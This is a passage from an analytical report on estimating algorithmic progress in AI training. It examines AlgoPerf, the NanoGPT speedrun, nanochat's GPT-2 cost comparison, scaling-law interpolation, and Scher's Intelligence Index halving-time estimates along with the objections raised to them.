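An entry that misses the target gets an infinite penalty, however close it came. When the organisers made every target 10% easier, the AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth place to second. On ResNet-50, for example, no entry reached the original target of 22.6% error in nearly 21 hours, but one version of Schedule-Free AdamW reached a target of 24.8% in 11% of that time, a little over two hours. Tightening the target by 2.2 percentage points therefore changes the compute needed from about two hours' worth to unknown.

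The contest measures time on fixed hardware, which doesn't automatically give a FLOP count. Dahl and colleagues chose time because entrants can redefine what a training step does, and because some good methods use chips that would otherwise sit idle. They suggested that assigning a standard weight to each basic operation might work instead, which would be close to counting FLOP.

Results from the two versions of AlgoPerf can't yet be used to measure progress over time, because the organisers moved from eight older chips to four newer ones and several targets became easier. One speech-recognition model had to reach a word error rate of 7.8% in the first version and 8.6% in the second. A fair comparison would require rerunning the older entries on the new hardware to the new targets.

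### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed recent series of records comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target loss of 3.28 comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Entrants may change the network design and training method, but they must use the same training data. Each record is a replanned run, because entrants shorten the schedule until the model only just reaches the target.

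A record has to be repeatable. Entrants must supply enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. With n runs whose losses have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic is

t = (3.28 − m) / (s / √n).

If ten runs average 3.2788 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, then t = 3.2, which is above the 2.8 needed for ten runs, and the record counts. With the same standard deviation, an average of 3.2792 would give t = 2.1 and fail. Entrants therefore have to aim about 0.001 below the target, which takes less than 1% more training, judging by the loss slopes in the previous section. The rule removes most of the benefit of a lucky run.

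Karpathy's reproduction took 45 minutes. The record was about three minutes by January 2025 and had fallen to 95.2 seconds by 2026, the factor of 28 mentioned earlier. Several halving times follow from these numbers:

- From May 2024 to January 2025, the time halved about every two months.
- From January 2025 to the 95-second record, it took more than a year to halve.
- Over the whole period of roughly two years, it halved about every five months.

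None of these is a good estimate of how fast the field was improving. The baseline used a five-year-old design that few people had tried to train as fast as possible, so within a few months the first entrants could apply ideas that researchers had developed since 2019. If the factor of 28 is spread over the seven years from GPT-2 to the 2026 record, the time fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year, or halved every 17 months. That starting date is more reasonable, although it assumes that the 2019 developers trained as well as Karpathy did in 2024, when he had better data.

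Because the hardware is fixed, its peak speed limits how many FLOP a run can use. Karpathy's run used about 10 billion tokens, or about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the formula 6ND. Eight chips could have done that in 45 minutes at about 35% of their peak speed. In 95.2 seconds, the same chips can do at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the record run used at most about a tenth of the baseline's compute, whatever its software. Real training runs never reach peak speed, so the true reduction is probably well over tenfold, and most of the time saved must have come from doing fewer operations.

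### Matching GPT-2 in dollars, time and FLOP

Karpathy's nanochat is a small, public program for training a chatbot from scratch. Since early 2026 it has included a record of the time needed to match the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on an average of 22 language benchmarks. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that nanochat did this in about three hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. He estimated that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, based on a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices at $8 an hour each.

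The cost fell by a factor of about 590 in seven years, halving about every nine months. Multiplying each machine's peak speed by the hours it ran gives about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP available to the 2019 run and about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ to the 2026 run, a ratio of roughly 95. The remaining factor of 6 comes from the falling price of a unit of peak speed.

Better use of the chips accounts for more. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 was trained on about 100 billion tokens, which would have taken about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11% of what the 2019 machines could have done. If the nanochat run's chips worked at half their peak speed, it used about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

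| What is compared | Reduction, 2019 to 2026 | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 590× | 9 months |
| Peak FLOP available | 95× | 13 months |
| FLOP used, nanochat at half of peak | 21× | 19 months |
| FLOP used, nanochat at full peak | 10× | 25 months |

The FLOP rows are uncertain because OpenAI never published how many passes over the training data it used for GPT-2. If GPT-2 was trained on twice as many tokens as assumed, both factors double, and the estimate at half of peak speed becomes a halving every 16 months. Even then, someone who read the dollar figure as algorithmic progress would overestimate the pace by about a factor of two.

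Unlike the speedrun, nanochat allows changes to the training data. By March 2026 the time to reach the target had fallen to about two hours, and the largest single improvement came from a new dataset. That gain may be specific to the benchmarks, since some web text resembles them more than other web text does.

### Which contests permit a FLOP figure?

A FLOP count has to account for the compute per example, the number of examples, and any large amount of extra work the training method does.

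| Contest | What the organisers fix | Can researchers calculate the FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| DAWNBench | Data and target | For entries that published their model, image sizes and epochs |
| MLPerf Training, closed division | Data, model, method and target | Yes, but the count reflects batch size more than better methods |
| MLPerf Training, open division | Data and target | Only from each entrant's own details |
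| AlgoPerf | Data, model, hardware and target | Approximately, from steps, batch sizes and the work done in each update |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Data, hardware and target | Yes, from the public code and logs |
| nanochat | Hardware and target | Yes, from the public code and logs |

Step counts alone would be misleading in AlgoPerf because entrants choose their own batch sizes. The work per update also differs. Muon repeatedly multiplies matrices, and *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* gives the work as 2m²n + m³ FLOP per repetition for an m by n weight matrix. The simplest version does the same calculation on every chip, so the hardware performs four times as many of these operations as the method needs. A researcher has to decide whether to count the duplicates.

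### Is the result specific to a small target?

The main objection to these contests is that entrants optimise for one small target, and their methods may not help elsewhere. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* criticises the speedrun because entrants can change the network and the training method together, which makes the source of a gain unclear, and because the runs are too short to show what happens in longer ones. It cites a 2026 comparison by Wen and colleagues in which Muon did best in short runs, but two other methods, SOAP and Kron, overtook it in longer ones.

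Small changes to a network can also reverse a ranking. Dahl and colleagues trained an image classifier with AdamW and with an older method, Nesterov momentum. Nesterov did better, with an error of 3.8% against AdamW's 4.1%. When they altered one detail in the network's last block, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. Adding a warm-up to the learning rate brought Nesterov back to 3.8%. An efficiency factor measured on the altered network without the warm-up would have shown a large advantage for AdamW that one extra setting could remove.

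AlgoPerf's original rules discouraged narrow tuning by also testing entries on altered tasks. The organisers wrote three altered versions of each task, changing details such as the type of normalisation, and chose one at random after entrants had submitted their code. An entry that failed the altered task got no credit for the original. One alteration made a small translation model unstable in the way that larger Transformers sometimes are. But the altered tasks are no larger than the originals, so they test robustness much better than they test performance at larger scale.

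Jordan accepts that some of the speedrun's changes probably won't work at larger sizes. The contest also has a second track with a model nearly three times as large. His best evidence that some changes do work at larger sizes concerns Muon, which became known through the speedrun. With Muon, he trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to match the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, in 10 hours on eight H100 chips. With AdamW, it took 13.3 hours. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

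This is good evidence that the contest can produce methods that scale, but Muon is one of dozens of changes by entrants. Its advantage of a third at 1.5 billion parameters is a small part of the speedrun's factor of 28, and most of the rest has no comparable test at that size.

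## How is the crossing point interpolated from models of different sizes?

A developer aiming for a lower target score would usually choose a smaller network and a shorter schedule, and the smaller network alone can halve the compute. Estimating that saving often requires no new training, because a line through the final scores of a released model family, plotted against training compute, estimates the compute for any score between them.

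### Why a smaller network reaches a low target with less compute

A large network uses more FLOP per example than a small one. Its extra capacity helps mainly late in training, when a small network has almost stopped improving. At a low target, the small network is still improving quickly, so the large network's extra FLOP add little benefit.

For example, Hernandez and Brown trained a shrunken ResNet-50 that needed 2.1 times less compute to match AlexNet. They used the scaling rule from *EfficientNet*, which changes depth, width and image resolution together, to make it 1.4 times shallower and 1.2 times narrower, with images 1.3 times smaller along each side.

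FLOP per image grow with depth, the square of width and the square of resolution, so the shrinking cut them by a factor of about 3.5. Total compute fell by a factor of only 2.1, so the small network must have learned less from each image and needed about 1.7 times as many epochs, or 13 to 14 instead of 8.

The saving lowers ResNet-50's compute to the target from 119 × 10¹⁵ to about 56 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and raises its efficiency factor relative to AlexNet from 2.2 to 4.7. ResNet-50 appeared 42 months after AlexNet, so the halving time for the compute needed to reach the target drops from 36 months to 19.

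The estimate also depends on how the family's models are scaled. In the same data, ResNet-34 needed as much compute as ResNet-50 to match AlexNet, and ResNet-18 needed only 1.2 times less. Both are standard versions that have fewer layers than ResNet-50 but still take full-sized images. Hernandez and Brown also cite results from *EfficientNet* in which scaling depth, width and image resolution together was at least five times as efficient as cruder scaling. An estimate from a badly scaled family will therefore be too high.

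Language models follow the same pattern. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens uses 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and ends at a loss of 2.13 under the loss law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. The table compares stopping that model early with the combination of size and data that needs the least compute under the same law.

| Target loss | 10-billion-parameter model, stopped at the target | Cheapest plan for the target | Ratio |
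|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.35 × 10²¹ FLOP (2.1 billion parameters) | 1.7 |
| 2.5 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP (0.9 billion parameters) | 2.9 |

The overshoot factor is 5 for the first target and 20 for the second, so the penalty for using an oversized network grows with the overshoot. ResNet-50 had an overshoot factor of 11 and a penalty of 2.1, which fits between the two rows, although the agreement between an image network and a language model may be chance. The law describes finished runs, so these ratios don't include the delay from a learning rate that has not yet fallen.

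### Fitting the line

Scores within a family tend to rise roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If F is a model's training compute and s its final score, the fit is

s = a + k · ln F,

where k is the gain in score each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Setting s equal to the target τ and solving gives the compute for the target:

F* = exp((τ − a) / k).

In the invented example, one model in the newer method's family scored 64 after 4 × 10²² FLOP and another scored 80 after 10²⁴ FLOP. The line through them has k = 5.0, or 3.4 points per doubling of compute, and it reaches 70 at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That makes the efficiency factor 12 and the halving time 6.7 months. The halving time was 8 months when the crossing was read from the large model's own curve, and 6 months when it came from the search over replanned runs.

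The interpolated compute is a little high because a straight line between two models reaches the target at a higher compute than the true curve does, as with two points on a training curve. Adding a third model that scores closer to the target removes most of this error. If a model in the family scored 74 after 2 × 10²³ FLOP, interpolating between 64 and 74 would give 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP for the target and a halving time of 6.1 months.

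With three or more members, a researcher can fit one line to all of them and estimate its error from the scatter. The standard error of the logarithm of the answer is approximately

(σ / k) · √(1/n + (ln F* − m)² / S),

where σ is the typical distance of the scores from the line, n the number of models, m the mean of ln F over the family, and S the sum of squared distances of ln F from that mean. Dividing by k means that a flat line turns small errors in score into large errors in compute. The term with m means that the error grows as the target moves away from the middle of the family.

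For the three invented models, the fitted line reaches 70 points at 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, with a standard error of about 20%. For a target of 55 points, which is below the scores of all three models, the line gives 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, with a standard error of a factor of 1.7. Three models are too few to estimate the scatter around the line well.

The formula also leaves out the curvature, which tends to make a straight line overstate the compute for a target inside the family's range and understate it outside. Beyond either end of the range, the line runs above a flattening curve and so reaches the target at too little compute. Continuing the steeper line through the two smallest models gives 9.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for 55 points, over 60% more than the line fitted to all three.

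Researchers often have to extrapolate downwards, because an old baseline's score can lie below that of the smallest model in a modern family. They extrapolate upwards to estimate how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. Hernandez and Brown proposed using scaling laws for this when the real run would be too expensive.

### A common scale for models that took different tests

Fitting a line requires every member to have taken the same test, and a test that separates small models is often too easy for large ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models and benchmarks on one scale by fitting

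score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise. Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It sets the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

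The researchers then relate capability to compute with

C = k · ln F + b,

in which b stands for the quality of the recipe. They estimate k within families, where the recipe stays the same, and use that k to calculate b for every other model with a known compute total. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

The three model families are Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. The last column converts the yearly factors into halving times.

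| Family used for k | k | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 5.2 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 6 months |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 2.8 months |
| Average | 0.168 | 6× | 4.7 months |

A small k shortens the halving time in two ways. Less of the rise in capability is attributed to compute, so Δb is larger, and this larger Δb is then divided by the smaller k. Between LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, Δb rises from 0.26 to 0.40 while k falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

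The researchers tried two ways of estimating k without families, and the results show why they preferred families. Fitting one line through all models with known compute gives k = 0.22 and a yearly fall of 2.7×, a halving every 8.4 months. This k is probably too high, because newer models had both more compute and better recipes, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. Fitting compute and release date together gives a yearly fall of about 20×, which implies a k of about 0.12. Compute and date rose together so steadily that small changes in the statistical model can change how much of the improvement is attributed to each.

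The main estimate leaves out distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of a larger model. A distilled model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, so it would look too efficient and flatten its family's line. Including distilled models let the researchers add Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with k = 0.15, and the yearly fall became 5×.

### How far GPT-4 went past Claude 2.0

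The same k can estimate the overshoot factor of a model that has no published training curve. GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on the scale and Claude 2.0 at 1.40. If 1.40 is the target, the formula gives

overshoot factor = exp((1.60 − 1.40) / k).

| Source of k | k | GPT-4's estimated overshoot factor |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 3.0 |
| Average of the three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 3.3 |
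| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 5.3 |

With the average value of k, GPT-4's recipe could have reached Claude 2.0's level with about 3.3 times less compute than its full run used. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, using the full run's compute would miss about eight months of progress.

The slope k in this calculation comes from other developers' models. OpenAI has published neither GPT-4's training compute nor a set of smaller models from the same recipe, so outsiders cannot fit a slope for GPT-4. The estimate starts from one model and extends downwards using the other models' slope, so it is an extrapolation even though both scores lie well inside the range of the data.

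Errors in the capability scores also matter, because the formula divides them by k. Capabilities fitted on benchmarks that AI companies report were on average 0.12 higher than capabilities fitted on those they don't report, though the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause. If only one of the two models gained 0.12 in this way, the overshoot factor would be wrong by a factor of two.

### Families trained past the compute-optimal point

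Developers often train small models on far more than the compute-optimal 20 or so tokens per parameter, because a small model costs less to run and extra training improves it. Meta trained every size of LLaMA 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model and 37 for the largest.

An overtrained model has used more compute than its score required. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a formula, derived from the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, for the least compute that reaches a loss L:

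C ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

The table applies that law to models trained on 15 trillion tokens. The first row is hypothetical and shows how quickly the excess grows as the network shrinks.

| Parameters | Compute used (FLOP) | Least compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion (hypothetical) | 9 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² | 8 |
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 2.0 |
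| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 |
| 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |

The smallest models in the family are the furthest from compute-optimal training, so interpolation overestimates the compute needed to reach a target near the small end. For a loss of 1.90, the line between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models gives 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the compute-optimal plan needs 1.4 × 10²⁴. Overtraining accounts for somewhat more than half of that gap, and interpolating with a straight line accounts for the rest.

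Second, the line is too steep, because only the small models score worse than they should for their compute. Under this law, the line from the smallest to the largest LLaMA 3.1 model is about 20% steeper than the compute-optimal path over the same range. A slope k that is 20% too high makes an overshoot factor of 3.3 look like 2.7.

Overtraining therefore cannot explain why LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest k of the three families, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not explain it either. LLaMA 3.1's greater scale may be part of the reason. By the same loss law, each e-fold of compute lowered the loss by 0.043 between the smallest and largest LLaMA 2 models, but by only 0.033 between the smallest and largest LLaMA 3.1 models. That is about a quarter less, while k is 40% lower. If capability rises in proportion to the fall in loss, which nobody has established, the smaller reduction in loss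 accounts for over half the difference in k. In that case, a researcher would do best to borrow k from a family trained with similar amounts of compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the crossing point from training curves. It trains each network on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that every run continues past the range of compute where its size does best. It then combines the curves of all sizes and keeps only the points that no other size beats at the same compute. The extra training does not change this boundary, because a larger network does better at that compute, but stopping too early would leave gaps in it.

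The boundary still includes checkpoints taken mid-run, before the learning rate had fallen. This delays the estimated crossing and raises the absolute compute figures, but the effect should largely cancel when the researchers compare two families trained in the same way. This method isn't available for most released families, because developers publish only the finished models.

### Using every model instead of a family

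Most models have no siblings, and few finish near any chosen target. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted one equation to all the models in their data, using each model's size, training tokens, publication date and final loss. Their starting point is the same law that gave the compute-optimal figures above, with added terms for progress over time:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β,

N_eff = N · exp(g_N · t), D_eff = D · exp(g_D · t).

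Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Effective parameters N_eff and effective data D_eff grow at the yearly rates g_N and g_D even if the actual parameter count and amount of data stay fixed, so a model from 2020 with a billion parameters behaves like a larger model from 2015. The researchers usually left out the constant for the loss that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it precisely from the data.

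Compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add. The halving time for compute is

T_C = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D).

The fitted coefficients give g_N of about 0.06 and g_D of about 0.9 a year. Data efficiency alone would halve the compute needed every nine months, parameter efficiency alone would take almost 12 years to halve it, and together they take a little under nine months. The paper's estimate of 8.4 months is the median from repeated refits to resampled data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

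This approach avoids the overshoot problem because it uses the loss each model reached, without estimating when the model passed another model's score. The equation also treats size and data separately, so it can account for the inefficiency of training a small network on many tokens. To find the compute for a target loss in a given year, a researcher sets L to the target and searches for the N and D that require the least compute.

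These benefits depend on the equation having the right form. The researchers compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation in the omitted results, but versions in which the exponents changed over time did nearly as well. The ten best versions together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

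The data cannot separate the two kinds of efficiency. The estimates of g_N and g_D move in opposite directions, so only their sum is well determined, and neither differs reliably from zero on its own. Compute and algorithms also improved together, as in the capability data, so the share due to each is uncertain.

About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, far less than the largest recent runs. Ho and colleagues plotted the combinations of size and data that would match GPT-2 or Chinchilla, but only within a factor of a thousand of the real model's values, because they considered longer extrapolations unreliable. Extending the 8-month halving trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain, larger than the gain between any pair of models in their data. A rougher check that compared only models with similar losses gave halving times of 6 to 15 months.

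The 4.7 months from the capability scale is near the fast end of the 4.5 to 14.3 month range. Ho and colleagues counted progress in predicting text during the main training stage, while benchmark capability also reflects later training, including training that teaches models to reason at length before answering.

### When the lines are not parallel

Using one k for every recipe assumes that the lines of different recipes are parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training families of LSTMs and Transformers of up to about 20 and 29 million parameters. After subtracting the loss that no model can remove, the researchers found

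LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 · C^(−0.067),

Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 · C^(−0.093).

The Transformer's excess loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows. To reach an excess loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. The two exponents imply that this ratio grows roughly as the LSTM's compute to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Extrapolating the fitted lines to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

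For the same two methods and the same dates, those factors amount to 3.0, 4.9 and 6.3 halvings, so the halving time at the 2017 scale is less than half that at the easiest target. The baseline's score therefore determines the scale at which progress is measured, and a researcher who picks a small, weak baseline will tend to find slower progress.

The lines for different Transformers are much closer to parallel. When the researchers undid four later changes to the design and training of their Transformer, the exponent only moved from −0.093 to −0.089. Using the slope from one Transformer family for another therefore seems reasonable, at least at these small scales.

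The paper extends the lines to about 10²² FLOP, which gives a central estimate of a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or a halving every 11 months. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which corresponds to halving times of 15 to 9 months.

The paper compares its factor of 3,360 with the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues and finds a 6.5-fold gap. But the 22,000 covers only 2014 to 2023. An 8-month halving time over eleven years would give a factor of about 93,000, so the real gap is closer to 28-fold.

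*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, uses an earlier version of these results to compare two ways of measuring progress from 2017 to 2025. If compute grows as it did for leading models, the gain is 21,400 times, so the compute needed for the same score halves about every 7 months. If compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155 times, nearly all of it from the move from LSTMs to Transformers, and the halving time is about 13 months. The earlier version put the Transformer's gain at 2017 compute at 91 times instead of 77, so both rates are probably somewhat too fast.

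Forethought also argues that the slope changes with mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. It cites two studies, one estimating that this saves a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10²⁰. They disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

The GPT-4 estimate uses a k of 0.168 taken from the LLaMA families, which are not mixtures of experts. Ho and colleagues mention a rumour that GPT-4 is one. If it is, its capability probably rose faster with compute than that of the LLaMA models, so its true k would be higher than 0.168 and its overshoot factor lower than 3.3.

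## What can be done when only final scores are known?

For most commercial models, the public has only one final score and one estimate of total training compute, usually made by someone outside the company. Developers rarely release training curves or smaller models from the same recipe, so outsiders usually cannot see when a model reached the target score or fit how scores change with compute. Epoch AI publishes a database of compute estimates and grades its confidence in each. Most cover only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

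Researchers who know only final scores and total compute usually use one of two methods. They can take the total compute of each model that finished at or above the target as the compute needed to reach it. Or they can compare only models whose final scores fall within a narrow band, and treat those scores as equal. Both methods leave some overshoot in the result.

### Counting every model at or above the target

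Aaron Scher's December 2025 estimate for MIRI's technical governance team, which gave a halving time of two to three months, includes every model at or above the target score. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

Scher set target scores in steps of 5. For each target, he listed the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and the slope gave the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the target.

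| Target score | First record | Last record | Number of records | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2023 | August 2025 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | March 2023 | April 2024 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | March 2023 | July 2025 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | March 2023 | July 2025 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | July 2024 | July 2025 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | December 2024 | September 2025 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 5 | 26× |
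| 40 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | February 2025 | September 2025 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | August 2025 | September 2025 | 2 | 6× |

The median of these rates is 16 times a year. Scher also took a weighted mean of the slopes. He chose the weights himself, giving 5 to the two lowest targets, 8 or 9 to those from 15 to 45, and zero to those above 45. The weighted mean was 57 times a year, which he rounded to 60.

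The weighted mean depends heavily on the target of 45, where six records fall within seven months. Leaving that target out lowers the mean from 57 to about 25 but hardly changes the median. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho dismisses the 30,000 as an obvious outlier and prefers the median. The choice also matters to policymakers, because *The Closing Window* gives them a range of 3 to 60 times a year and cites Scher's post among its sources.

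Errors in the compute estimates also push the rate up, because a large underestimate sets a record and an overestimate usually doesn't. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year, partly because the database had wrong figures for two small models.

### Overshoot at both ends of a series

GPT-4 scored 21.5 and was the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20. Its full training compute is therefore the first data point in four series, including the one for a score of 5, which a much smaller run could surely have reached. The data left out weaker models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 8.3 but had no compute estimate.

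Overshoot also affects the last records. The last records for the five targets from 30 to 50 all date from 10 September 2025, which suggests that one model scoring at least 50 set them all. If so, the last record for a target of 30 is the total compute of a model whose final score was at least 20 points higher.

These two errors work against each other. If O_first and O_last are the overshoot factors of the first and last models in a series that spans Δt years, a line through those two points gives

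measured yearly fall = true yearly fall × (O_first / O_last)^(1/Δt).

If GPT-4 could have reached a score of 5 with a tenth of its compute, and the last model in that series didn't overshoot, the true rate would be about 6 times a year instead of the measured 16, because the series spans 2.4 years. The series for a score of 30 spans only 0.7 years. If its last model could have reached 30 with a quarter of its compute, and its first model didn't overshoot, the true rate would be about 116 times a year instead of the measured 17. Scher's lines run through all the records in a series, which reduces both effects, but overshoot still distorts the annual rate more when the series is short.

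Scher reran the analysis with only the compute estimates in which Epoch AI has most confidence, which excluded GPT-4. The series for a score of 10 then began in July 2023 with a different model, and its yearly fall shrank from a factor of 70 to a factor of 1.2. The series for 15 and 20 began more than a year later than before, and their yearly factors rose from 11 to 33 and from 9 to 40. Across all targets, the median fell from 16 to 13 and the weighted mean from 57 to 47. GPT-4's overshoot therefore distorts individual series badly, but it doesn't explain why the overall estimate is high.

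A researcher can avoid overshoot in the first model by using its own score as the target, as Hernandez and Brown did with AlexNet. Scher does this as a sanity check with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its scores with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less. The newer model may have overshot the target, so 11 is a lower limit on the gain, and the halving time is at most about two months.

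That comparison has a different weakness, which is that some of the newer model's higher score comes from compute spent on answering, and a count of training FLOP leaves this out. The newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while the older one produced 8.5 million. The two base models, before any training in reasoning, were very close on a different set of benchmarks, so there is little overshoot to correct and the factor of 11 probably holds for them too.

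### Models that used too much compute for their own score

In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two models drove the results: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is first in the series for 25, and xAI's Grok 3, which is first in the series for 45. Many people believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A rate measured from such a model shows how quickly others caught up with a compute-heavy run, and Shah thought it should be kept separate from the rate for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

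Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used excess compute to reach their own scores, which is a different problem from overshoot. Llama 3.1 405B scored between 25 and 30, and Grok 3 between 45 and 50, so neither finished more than five points above the target it was first to reach. A published training curve would therefore barely help. The clearest sign of the excess is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored 49.9 with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week.

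Scher replied by removing models one at a time and refitting the lines. Without Grok 3, the series for a target score of 45 still fell by a factor of about 3,000 a year. Without either model, the weighted mean factor over all targets dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The series for 30, 35 and 40, which include neither model, fall by factors of 16 to 26 a year.

Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models explained the result. He still thought the drop from 57 to 44 was large for a change that probably came from Grok 3 alone, so he preferred the median. He also agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress.

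Scher's other objection, that the results vary too widely, is harder to answer. The method can't give a rate below 1, and its results for single targets ranged from 1.15 to 19,400 times a year. When Scher included Grok 4, whose compute estimate is less certain, it became the first model in the series for every target score from 50 to 65, and one rate reached 10¹⁶. The choice of target and of included models therefore affects the results more than it should. The median is much steadier than the individual rates, but it can't remove a bias that most of the series share.

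Missing compute estimates add to the problem. According to Scher, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level first and plausibly with less compute, but he had no good estimate of o1's compute. If the data had included o1, Grok 3 might not have been the first model in a series.

### A forecast that nobody has scored

Scher ended with a forecast that could test the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 times less, and gave an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Shah, accepting Scher's data as given, predicted 3 × 10²³, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

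Nobody appears to have published a result for either forecast, and a score of 65 is no longer comparable with the same score on earlier versions of the index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1, which upgraded three of the tests, dropped another and changed the weights. On 6 August it listed Claude Opus 5 as the leading model, with a score of 63.

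Version 4.2 of the index, announced on 4 September, dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that Artificial Analysis considered saturated, and added two tests of long, realistic tasks. Version 4.3 made the coding tasks harder, according to Artificial Analysis' announcement. The index has since reached version 5.0.1, which has nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

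Read literally, the forecast would probably fail because no model had reached 65 on the newer versions of the index by August. That failure would reflect the change in scale, since DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp wouldn't score 65.9 on them either. A fairer test would run the 2026 models on the old version, or rerun DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on a newer one and find the least compute used by a model that matched its score. Both would need compute estimates for small 2026 models. The result would still be the lowest total training compute, so it would include a model's whole run even if that model finished well above the target.

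### Comparing models within a narrow band

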